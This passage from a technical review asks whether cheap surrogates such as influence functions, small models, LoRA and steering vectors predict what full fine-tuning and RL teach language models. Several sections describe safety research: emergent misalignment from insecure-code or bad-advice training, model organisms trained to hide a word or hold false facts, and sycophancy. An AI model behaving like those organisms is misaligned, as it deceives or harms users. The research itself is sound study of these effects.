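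Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined why predictions of this general type go wrong. They left one example out of a single training step, repeated the remaining steps, and compared the outcome with the prediction. One large error arose because existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, while most language models train with AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to its past gradients. At the lowest learning rates (which set the size of each training step) they tried, allowing for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the corrected method reached only 0.28 on Llama. In small image classifiers, predictions were also worse for examples that the model saw early, since errors had more steps in which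 to build up.

Even an exact gradient can fail to predict the results of a long run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. They tested whether the models could add and then multiply after seeing only problems in which multiplication came first. Over the full run of the smaller model, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size removed the overflow, but the LDS was still only 0.17–0.22, which is indistinguishable from guessing with 12 subsets per run. For windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the LDS was 0.86–0.99.

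When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one, so the windows did not show which blocks matter in general. Broader patterns did recur. Worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall. An accurate influence score for one run may therefore provide little information about the recipe, and a claim about the recipe needs evidence from several runs.

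Lee and colleagues also deleted whole families of data during a longer stretch of training. Without any worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of blocks at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic. Yet the average influence of a worked example had been close to zero, so adding up the individual scores would probably not have predicted the drop. This is a serious limitation because developers tend to ask about whole categories rather than a random 1% of the data. OpenAI, for example, wanted to know what the reward for a Nerdy style had done.

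### Do influential examples contain the reason?

Even if removing a training example changes the model as predicted, it may not be obvious what the model learned from that example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this with GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", or a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and used filters to find the training sentences relevant to it. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept the test items that only the first model got right. They then checked whether three kinds of influence function picked out those sentences as influential.

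The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. How often they did varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. For instance, someone looking through the most influential examples for a model's flattery might find texts that merely resemble the test prompt. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite 2025 work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time.

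*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise notes several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of deleting or reweighting data. MAGIC's near-perfect scores are the exception, but they hold for small random deletions in one repeatable run. None of these tests covers reinforcement learning, where removing one prompt changes the model slightly, which can change every answer it later writes and learns from.

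### Predicting circuits before fine-tuning

The same mathematics can also predict a mechanism. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to predict which parts of a model would matter for a task after supervised fine-tuning from its weights before fine-tuning. Analysing the original model as it stands is not enough, because a model that can't yet do a task has no circuit for it.

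They began with a very short training run, using 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate, and took the resulting weight change Δ as the direction of training. They then assumed that full training would continue *K* times as far in the same direction. If E(θ) is a component's estimated effect on the answer and S(θ) is the gradient of E with respect to the weights, the prediction is

E(final) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔ)] · KΔ

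The formula multiplies the line's length by the average of the slopes at its two ends. Since nobody knows in advance how far training will go, Chen and colleagues averaged the predictions over ten values of *K*. But real training can change direction, and then the far end of the line is the wrong place to measure the slope.

Most of their evidence concerns whether the predictions help in choosing what to train. In one experiment, they fine-tuned only the highest-ranked 20% of the weights of Mistral-7B. On arithmetic questions, accuracy was 98.8% with the predicted ranking, 87.2% with a ranking from the short run and 55.8% with one from the original model. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 15.7%, which is about what guessing would score, since their sample questions have seven answer options. The full run had evidently failed, so outperforming it may be weak evidence that the ranking predicts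 what successful full training does.

On the names task that Zhang and colleagues used to test GPT-2's circuits, Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned all of Mistral's weights and compared the 50 most important components with the 50 they had predicted. The overlap was greater when the short run used 1% of the data than when it used 10%, presumably because a small step gives a cleaner estimate of the initial direction. With only one or two examples, the estimates became erratic. All the tasks had one-token answers, which leaves out most of what post-training teaches a chat model.

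### Small models and large ones

Training a small model avoids the linear approximation. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different selections of data and compared their losses on six test sets. The largest model had 760 million parameters. Data that lowered its loss generally also lowered the loss of models with 57 million parameters, which were trained with 175 times less compute.

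On HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of common-sense reasoning, even small models whose accuracy was no better than chance could predict which data would help the large model. This is possible because a model's loss depends on the probability it gives the right answer, which can double from 10% to 20% without that answer becoming its first choice. Such a small model would be useless as a copy of the large one because its answers are close to random. The surrogates in the earlier examples failed in the opposite way, by matching the outputs for the wrong reasons.

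The smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the large model, still tracked it on four test sets. They tracked it much less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test reading comprehension and general knowledge. The 57-million-parameter models also tracked the large one less reliably on individual SQuAD questions than on individual HellaSwag questions. Choosing individual training examples for the large model was a harder task, and the benefit of using a small model to do it began to shrink when the small model used only a quarter of the large one's compute. A surrogate may therefore be good enough to compare ten data sets but not to pick the best documents within one.

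In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, training 1,050 models across 25 data sets, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. They tested how often small models could predict which of two data sets would produce the better billion-parameter model. Models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, but results varied greatly by benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, while predictions for BoolQ were hardly better than chance until the researchers used checkpoints of the billion-parameter models. At small sizes, the probability a model assigned to the right answer was often a better guide than its accuracy, which fits the finding about models at chance.

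A ranking can get 80% of pairs right and still lead to a bad choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalysed the same results and considered a hypothetical ranking that is correct except that it puts the worst data set first. That ranking gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, so it scores 92%, higher than any of the small models. A developer who trusted it would pick the worst data set and lose 7.6 percentage points of accuracy, the entire gap between worst and best.

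Small runs can also misrank data sets because of the settings researchers use. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a data set with a version that had more duplicates removed. At one learning rate, the original produced the better small model, but at a slightly higher rate, the version with fewer duplicates did. Researchers often use the same settings for every data set to keep the comparison fair, while the team that trains the final model will tune the settings to the data set it receives.

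Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in the test loss is approximately

Δℓ ≈ −ηa + ½η²c

where *a* measures how well the gradient from the training data lines up with the gradient of the test loss, and *c* is the curvature of the test loss in the direction of the step. Suppose data set A has a = 1 and c = 2, while B has a = 0.8 and c = 1. At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.09 and B by 0.075. At η = 0.5, A lowers it by 0.25 and B by 0.275, so the order reverses.

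Their remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate, which keeps each step in the range where the linear term dominates. They ranked 23 data sets with a 125-million-parameter model and compared the result with billion-parameter models tuned separately for each data set. At a common learning rate, the two rankings differed widely. At a rate 30 times lower, the rank correlation rose above 0.95, even though such slow training produces a poor model. The proof that a low learning rate preserves the order of data sets covers only a simplified type of network, and the experiments stopped at a billion parameters.

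All four studies cover pretraining, where a model gets a signal from every token it fails to predict. Even a small model that does very badly at a task can therefore show that some data help. This may not hold in reinforcement learning, where a model that never succeeds may never receive a reward.

### Narrow data

A training run can also take little compute because its data cover only one subject, as in most model organisms. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 of them, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six played a game in which they had to hide a word. The remaining one had trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

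The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the difference reflected what each model had been trained on. When they translated it into words, they got "cat" and "kitty" for the cat model, and "stocks" and "investments" for the model trained on risky financial advice. Adding the difference back as a steering vector made models write text resembling their training data. When GPT-5 investigated the models, access to these results made it more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying the details, compared with only chatting with the models.

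The likely cause is that every training example shared a subject, so the model could lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When the researchers removed this constant bias, the models got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model learned the intended lesson less well. Ordinary chat training covers many subjects, so it should leave a much fainter trace.

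An interpretability method that works on narrowly trained model organisms may fail on a chat model, because it may only be detecting a constant shift that narrow training adds to the activations. If that shift is most of what narrow training does, a steering vector will reproduce the effects unusually well, and a test on narrow data would exaggerate how well steering vectors can stand in for broader post-training. Mixing other data into the training set is an obvious precaution, but the researchers warn that narrow training may have other side effects they didn't find.

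### A sandbox for reinforcement learning

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used tasks so simple that they could control almost everything about them. In one, the model had to produce a particular film quotation. It received a reward only for the complete quotation, apart from a penalty for rambling. The researchers measured how often each model produced the quotation before and after RL, using 10,000 attempts each time:

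| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The starting rate mattered more than size, since the largest model learned nothing. After Clay and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's rate to 42.8% with supervised training, RL raised it to 100%. A small model could therefore be a misleading surrogate for a large one in RL. A researcher who tested only the two smallest models might have concluded that the reward hardly works, but Qwen2-7B learned the task almost perfectly. A short run of Qwen2-7B could have led to the same mistake, because the model made no visible progress for the first 40 steps.

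When Clay and colleagues instead rewarded partial success, scoring answers by how closely they resembled the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They found a similar effect on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training and 10.2% after training with a reward for the right answer alone. With credit for five intermediate steps, it reached 92.2%. Clay and colleagues take these results as evidence that RL can do more than amplify what a model already does, contrary to the conclusion that *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* drew from its steering-vector results.

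The evidence is weaker for mathematics in general. The experiment trained and tested the model on a single problem, and the grader had the solution, so the reward could lead the model to it step by step. The model also solved the problem about once in 25 attempts before training. The experiment does show that whether RL can teach a model something new may depend on the reward, so a surrogate with a different reward could give a different answer.

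The need for at least an occasional reward should hold for models of any size, because it follows from how RL works. The numerical thresholds, however, depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance in 1,000. A company that runs more attempts could therefore train a behaviour that could not be trained in the sandbox.

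Clay and colleagues also rewarded models at random. Earlier researchers had found that this can improve Qwen models at mathematics, and it did so again with 100 mathematics problems as prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, the same model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. A version of OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's head start in mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics problems after training on the 100 prompts, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions were nearly unchanged. With the varied prompts, all three abilities collapsed. The number of prompts changed along with their variety, so the experiment can't separate the effect of narrow subject matter from that of repetition. But a surrogate would normally have both fewer and narrower prompts than the full run, and for Qwen it would have predicted an improvement on a test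 where the broader run made the model worse.

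## Does restricting what training may change alter what the model learns?

A restricted training run can use the same model, data and reward as the full run, which avoids the errors that come from small models and narrow prompts. But it may reach the full run's score by learning something different.

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero. In every training example, x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the correct output is 2. Full training changes the weights equally and ends with both at 1. If only w₁ can change, training ends with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. Both models fit the data perfectly, but when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the fully trained model outputs 1 and the restricted one outputs 2.

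In this example the restricted run cannot represent the full solution. Suppose instead that both weights can change, but each training step moves w₁ ten times as far as w₂. Training then ends with w₁ at about 1.82 and w₂ at about 0.18. This run could have represented the full solution, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, reached different weights. So even if a small change could reproduce the full run's behaviour, training that allows only small changes may not find it.

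Both problems can affect LoRA. Its rank limits which changes it can represent, and it also takes different steps. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix and η is the learning rate, a step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by −ηG in full fine-tuning. LoRA adjusts B and A instead, so to a first approximation the matrix changes by

−η (G AᵀA + B BᵀG)

B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so the first step is −ηG AᵀA. The random matrix AᵀA strengthens some parts of the gradient and weakens others, and at low rank it removes most of the gradient's components. Raising the rank preserves more of the gradient but doesn't make the step identical to that of unrestricted training.

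Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tested the difference between representing a solution and finding it. They trained rank-64 LoRAs by preference optimization and split each finished update into its 16 strongest directions and the rest. When they loaded each part into the base model separately, the strongest directions produced most of the change in behaviour and the rest produced almost none. When they combined the strongest directions from one run with the weaker ones from another, the resulting model behaved more like the model from the run that supplied the strongest directions.

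They then repeated the training but kept only the 16 strongest directions after every step. The resulting models improved on some familiar tests but fell far short of the unrestricted LoRA, especially out of distribution. The weaker directions evidently helped training reach its solution, although they did little by themselves after training. One possible reason is that directions that would have become important start out weak and are deleted before they can grow. The unrestricted run was also a LoRA, so the experiment doesn't show how full fine-tuning would compare.

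### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two methods by looking at the weights. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part maps one input direction vᵢ to one output direction uᵢ, scaled by σᵢ, its singular value. The parts with the largest singular values have the most influence on what the matrix does.

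An intruder dimension is a direction in the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the directions in the original one. If yⱼ is a direction in the fine-tuned matrix and the xᵢ are those in the original, yⱼ is an intruder when

maxᵢ |cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)| < ε

for some threshold ε. To count intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues decompose both versions of a matrix and take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned one. They compare each with every direction in the original, count those whose best match falls below ε, and add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

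An intruder can lie within the space that the original directions cover, because an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them. LoRA probably produces intruders because it has to put its whole change into a few directions. A rank-1 LoRA puts a change of total size 10 into a single direction with a strength of 10, which may exceed nearly everything already in the matrix. Full fine-tuning could spread a change of the same size over 4,096 directions with a strength of about 0.16 each, leaving the strongest original directions almost unchanged.

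The researchers examined Llama models fine-tuned on mathematics, code or instructions, and RoBERTa, a smaller model, fine-tuned on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among the ten strongest directions. LoRA produced them in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 on mathematics. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-2,048 LoRA has 16.8 million trainable numbers, as many as the matrix, so raising the rank to 2,048 removes the limit on trainable numbers along with the intruders.

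High rank did not always prevent intruders. LoRA usually multiplies its correction by α/r, where *r* is the rank and α is a constant the researcher chooses. The rank-2,048 result used α = 2r. With α fixed at 8, the models did equally well on the task they were trained for, but intruders appeared at every rank and the models forgot more of what they had learned before.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

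W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning. Setting λ to 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. In a rank-256 LoRA trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. These results are good evidence that intruders cause forgetting in LoRA models, and that the models can still do the task when intruders are weakened.

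Full fine-tuning usually forgets more than LoRA, yet it has almost no intruders, so something else must cause its forgetting. A researcher who used LoRA to explain forgetting in a full run would find a real cause, tested by intervention, that hardly exists in the full run. LoRA's forgetting also isn't a reliable lower limit on full fine-tuning's, because LoRA sometimes forgot more at high learning rates. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, LoRA also lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost them fastest. Post-training often has several stages, so a comparison after only one could miss this effect.

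### When LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the methods on programming and mathematics, using up to about 20 billion tokens of training data. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an AI company that offers fine-tuning, reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the smaller data sets typical of post-training, under several conditions:

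- LoRA must cover all the layers, above all the MLPs. Using it only on attention gave worse results even with the same number of trainable weights.
- It needs enough trainable weights to hold what the data teach. Low-rank LoRAs kept pace at first and then learned more slowly.
- Its learning rate should be about ten times that of full fine-tuning.
- The batch size, the number of examples per training step, should not be too large. In some tests, LoRA fell further behind as batches grew, and a higher rank did not help.

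The batch-size problem seems to arise because training has trouble finding a solution, not because the model can't represent one. Thinking Machines attributes the problem to training a product of two matrices instead of the matrix itself.

For RL on mathematics, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains this by estimating how much information the reward provides. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the mark provides at most about one bit. With 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, the total is at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable weights, more than enough to absorb that information. By this reasoning, even steering vectors, the tightest of the common restrictions, might be enough for some tasks.

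But having enough room to fit the data does not determine which solution training finds. In the two-weight example, a single weight was enough, and training still found a different solution. Thinking Machines compared losses, rewards and benchmark scores, and noticed that both kinds of run learned to write longer reasoning and to backtrack. These similarities are encouraging, but two models could share them and still solve different problems or use different internal steps.

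The LoRAs that matched full fine-tuning may still have contained intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in RoBERTa models that were as accurate as fully fine-tuned ones. They also found them at every rank when they kept α fixed. Thinking Machines kept α fixed too, though at a larger value, using 32 for every rank up to 512. Because a LoRA can match full fine-tuning's accuracy and still contain intruders, even if Ferrao and colleagues are right that their adapter with labelled features is equivalent to a form of LoRA, this would not make it equivalent to full fine-tuning.

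### How much does reinforcement learning change?

If full RL changed a model only slightly, there would be less for a restricted run to miss. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the weights that stayed the same in published models. In six of the seven models trained by RL, 70% to 86% of the weights had not changed, and in the seventh, 47% had not. For models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the unchanged share ranged from 2% to 60% and was mostly below 25%.

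Whether a weight counts as unchanged depends partly on the precision at which it is stored. In the common bfloat16 format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding can hide smaller changes. A sparse update can still change many weights. Even in the 7-billion-parameter model with the fewest changes, about a billion weights changed, far more than a rank-1 LoRA can adjust independently.

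Separate RL runs also don't seem to converge on the same small change. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each pair trained by RL from the same starting model, and found that the updates within each pair were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Averaging two such models hurt performance on school mathematics, while averaging two supervised models improved it. The models came from different projects with different training recipes, so randomness alone may not explain why the updates differ. Still, a restricted run whose update is perpendicular to the full run's may differ from it no more than a second full run would.

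Several studies report that a small part of an RL update can reproduce most of its effect. For a surrogate, it matters whether researchers identified that part after ordinary training or restricted training to it from the start.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) takes early checkpoints from an RLVR run (RL with an automatic check as the reward). For each weight matrix, it finds the one direction that best describes how all the entries have moved together. Movement along that direction is almost linear over time, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices, so the method extends the line to predict later checkpoints. The path of training is "rank-1" in a different sense from a rank-1 LoRA, because the direction can involve every entry of the matrix and the change can have any rank as a matrix. The method also needs the start of the run to find the direction, so it doesn't show that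 a run limited to rank-1 changes would take the same path.

Another approach looks at the change in the model's outputs. The Qwen Pilot Team's *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from Alibaba, measures how much RL raised or lowered the probability of each token:

Δ log p = log p_RL(token) − log p_base(token)

In one experiment, as the base model wrote answers to competition problems, the RL model replaced any token that RL had made much less likely. Replacing about 10% of the tokens was enough to reach the RL model's accuracy. Selecting tokens by the size of the change in likelihood, regardless of its direction, required more replacements. Because the finished RL model was used to select and replace the tokens, the result shows where its behaviour differs from the base model's, but not what a smaller training run could have learned.

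The team also stopped the model from sampling its least likely tokens during training, and even a mild version of this substantially reduced final performance. Tokens that the model rarely chooses evidently matter for learning, so a model trained in a restricted run that rarely produces them might never learn what it would in the full run.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, provide stronger evidence for restricted runs because they chose the trainable weights before training. For each weight θᵢ, they estimated its Fisher value, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to that weight:

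Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(answer) / ∂θᵢ)²]

They prove that the expected gradient for a weight can be no larger than √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the reward. If Fᵢ is tiny, RL will probably change that weight little at first. The 1% of weights with the highest Fᵢ included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance.

The researchers then trained only the highest-ranked weights of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, keeping the rest frozen throughout. Training 0.1% of the weights recovered 85% of the full run's gain, and training 5% recovered 99%. Random selections of the same size did worse. Because only the selected weights could change, this small set was enough to find a good solution as well as to represent one.

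But these figures are shares of the gain on one mathematics test. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng also point out that the set of weights that supports learning need not be unique. Earlier work they cite found that other small sets, including random ones, could also be enough. If several sets can produce the same gain, success with one of them doesn't show that the full run depended on it.

The direction of the full update is another reason for caution. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that RL tends to avoid a matrix's strongest directions and preserve its original structure. A LoRA with intruders instead adds new directions among the strongest. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues studied supervised training, so LoRAs trained by RL may behave differently.

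### The same harmful data, two kinds of training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, can be used to test whether a restricted run and a full run behave differently outside the training task. If both learn the same thing from such data, they should become misaligned to a similar degree.

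Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5-32B and the original 6,000 examples of insecure code. Each run started from the same weights and took the same number of steps. The researchers collected 800 answers from each model to eight questions unrelated to code and had another language model judge the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

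They also looked for a shared internal direction. They subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones, and measured whether training had moved the model's activations that way. A cosine of 1 would mean that all the movement was towards misalignment, and a negative value means that the model moved away from it. The table shows single runs of the instruction-tuned model:

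| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

Someone predicting the full run from the rank-1 run would have wrongly expected a broadly misaligned model. The full run did learn from the data, since about 10% of its answers contained insecure code, compared with 1.4% for rank 1. Code answers can hide misalignment that would show in prose, but even among coherent prose answers, the misalignment rate for full fine-tuning was at most 1.6% at the learning rates in the main comparison.

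The difference between rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning is better established than the trend across ranks. Over four further runs of each, 3.4% of the LoRA models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned models, although one of the four LoRA runs showed almost no misalignment. The trend across ranks comes from one run per rank, and the higher-rank LoRAs also fitted the training data more closely, so rank may not be the only cause. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so a test on models of those sizes would have missed the difference.

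The internal evidence is less secure, because Drake and Eberstadt estimated the direction from LoRA models, using answers to the same eight questions. When they measured the movement on a separate set of answers, every instruction-tuned model, including the LoRAs, had moved away from misalignment. Full fine-tuning had still moved furthest (−0.21, compared with −0.03 to −0.08), so the order stayed the same but the change of sign disappeared.

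They suggest that a low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already has, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without the persona. They found that moving the original model towards the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, while the same shift barely changed the fully fine-tuned model's loss. But the shift also lowered the original model's loss on secure code by about 70% as much, so most of the benefit was not specific to insecure code.

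When the training data was bad medical advice, the methods agreed much more closely. A rank-32 LoRA gave misaligned answers 25.1% of the time and full fine-tuning 22.1%. The same restriction was therefore a reasonable guide to the full run's misalignment on this data set but a poor one on the other. Whether the effect appears also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found that it was far from universal among 12 open models.

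A remedy that works in a restricted run may not work in full fine-tuning. In the insecure-code experiments, preventing training from changing the model along the misalignment direction reduced misalignment. In full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, steering the model away from that data set's own misalignment direction during training raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%. The data and the intervention also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, but a developer who tested a remedy only on a restricted run could make the full run worse.

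LoRA and full fine-tuning might work through different components even if they moved a model in the same internal direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares the attention heads that contribute to misalignment in three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. All three were trained with LoRA, so the comparison cannot show whether full fine-tuning relies on the same heads.

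## How much of reinforcement learning can a few fixed vectors reproduce?

In mathematics and image generation, steering vectors have recovered nearly all of the measured gain from RL, although they restrict training even more than a rank-1 LoRA does. Some researchers take this as evidence that RL mainly steers abilities the model already had.

### Training on a reward or fitting to a finished model

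*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* trained one vector per layer on a reward. For each problem *x*, the model writes several answers, and each answer *y* earns a reward r(y) of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The vectors *s* then move in the direction

Σ a(y) ∇ₛ log p(y | x), where a(y) = r(y) − (average reward for this problem)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, a(y) is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, so the update makes the correct answers more likely. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, full RL uses the same rule to change every weight, while the vectors contain only about 131,000 numbers.

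Meral and colleagues mostly fitted their vectors to finished models instead. They worked with diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image over many steps. At each step, the model predicts a "velocity", the direction in which to move the noisy image. The researchers took images from the RL-tuned generator, added noise to them, and adjusted the vectors to minimise

E ‖v_steered − v_RL‖²

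This is the average squared difference between the velocities predicted by the original model with the vectors and by the RL-tuned model.

If fixed vectors trained on reward succeed, then RL can find a good solution by adjusting those vectors alone, though full RL may find a different one. When the vectors are instead fitted to a model already trained with full RL, success shows only that fixed vectors can imitate that model's solution.

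### From a weight change to a shift in activations

Consider a layer that multiplies its input *z* by a matrix W. If training adds ΔW to the matrix, and z̄ is the average input, the new output is

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz̄ + ΔW(z − z̄)

A steering vector can reproduce the term ΔWz̄ exactly because that term is the same for every input, but it cannot reproduce the last term, which varies with the input.

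In a whole network, weight changes also affect the inputs to later layers. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, handle this with a linear approximation, which again becomes less accurate as the weight change grows. They multiply a weight update by a strength *s* and approximate an activation *h* as

h(x; s) ≈ h(x; 0) + s · ∂h/∂s (x; 0)

The derivative is a direction in activation space, but it depends on the input *x*, so the method averages it over a sample of inputs. The average is the best single vector in the least-squares sense, but it can still be a poor approximation. If the derivative is (2, 0) for half the inputs and (0, 2) for the rest, the average is (1, 1), which is wrong for every input.

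The place where the vector enters also matters. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared small weight changes in an MLP with small shifts in its activations. A common kind of MLP computes

W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here *h* is the input, φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To first order, changing W_g or W_u has an effect of the same form as shifting *h*. Changing W_d adds another term, ΔW_d m, which a shift after the MLP can match but a shift before it cannot. A shift after the MLP still misses changes in attention, so Adila and colleagues recommend adding the shift to the output of the whole layer, as the RL experiments do.

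In the conference version of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, adapters came within 0.4–1.5% of full fine-tuning. This is weak evidence for fixed vectors, because the adapters can compute a different shift for each input. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (Sprocket Lab, 2025), by the same group, describes an adapter with a LoRA-like structure and an added non-linearity.

Even these more flexible shifts cannot always match a weight change. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F is its MLP. Training only the MLP's output weights can rescale F(x) but leaves x unchanged, while multiplying the layer's output by a constant rescales both. If F(x) = ReLU(x) and x is negative, F(x) is zero, so changing those weights has no effect, but rescaling the whole output still changes it.

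Attention also limits what a fixed vector can reproduce. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that, in a simplified form of attention, rank-1 changes to the value or output matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, always shift activations along one direction. Rank-1 changes to the query or key matrices, which determine how much weight each token gets, shift activations in directions that depend on the context. When all these matrices could change, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully to the result. A fixed vector may therefore be a poor approximation if training mainly changes how the model weights tokens.

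### Mathematics with one vector per layer

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* compared vectors with full RL on seven language models. Both kinds of training used DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and the tests were six benchmarks ranging from textbook problems to competitions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the share of the gain recovered calculated from those averages:

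| Model | Before RL | Vectors | Full RL | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |

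The vectors clearly fell short of reinforcement learning only on the Llama model without instruction tuning. Differences of a few points elsewhere probably mean little, since the researchers trained and tested on a limited set of problems.

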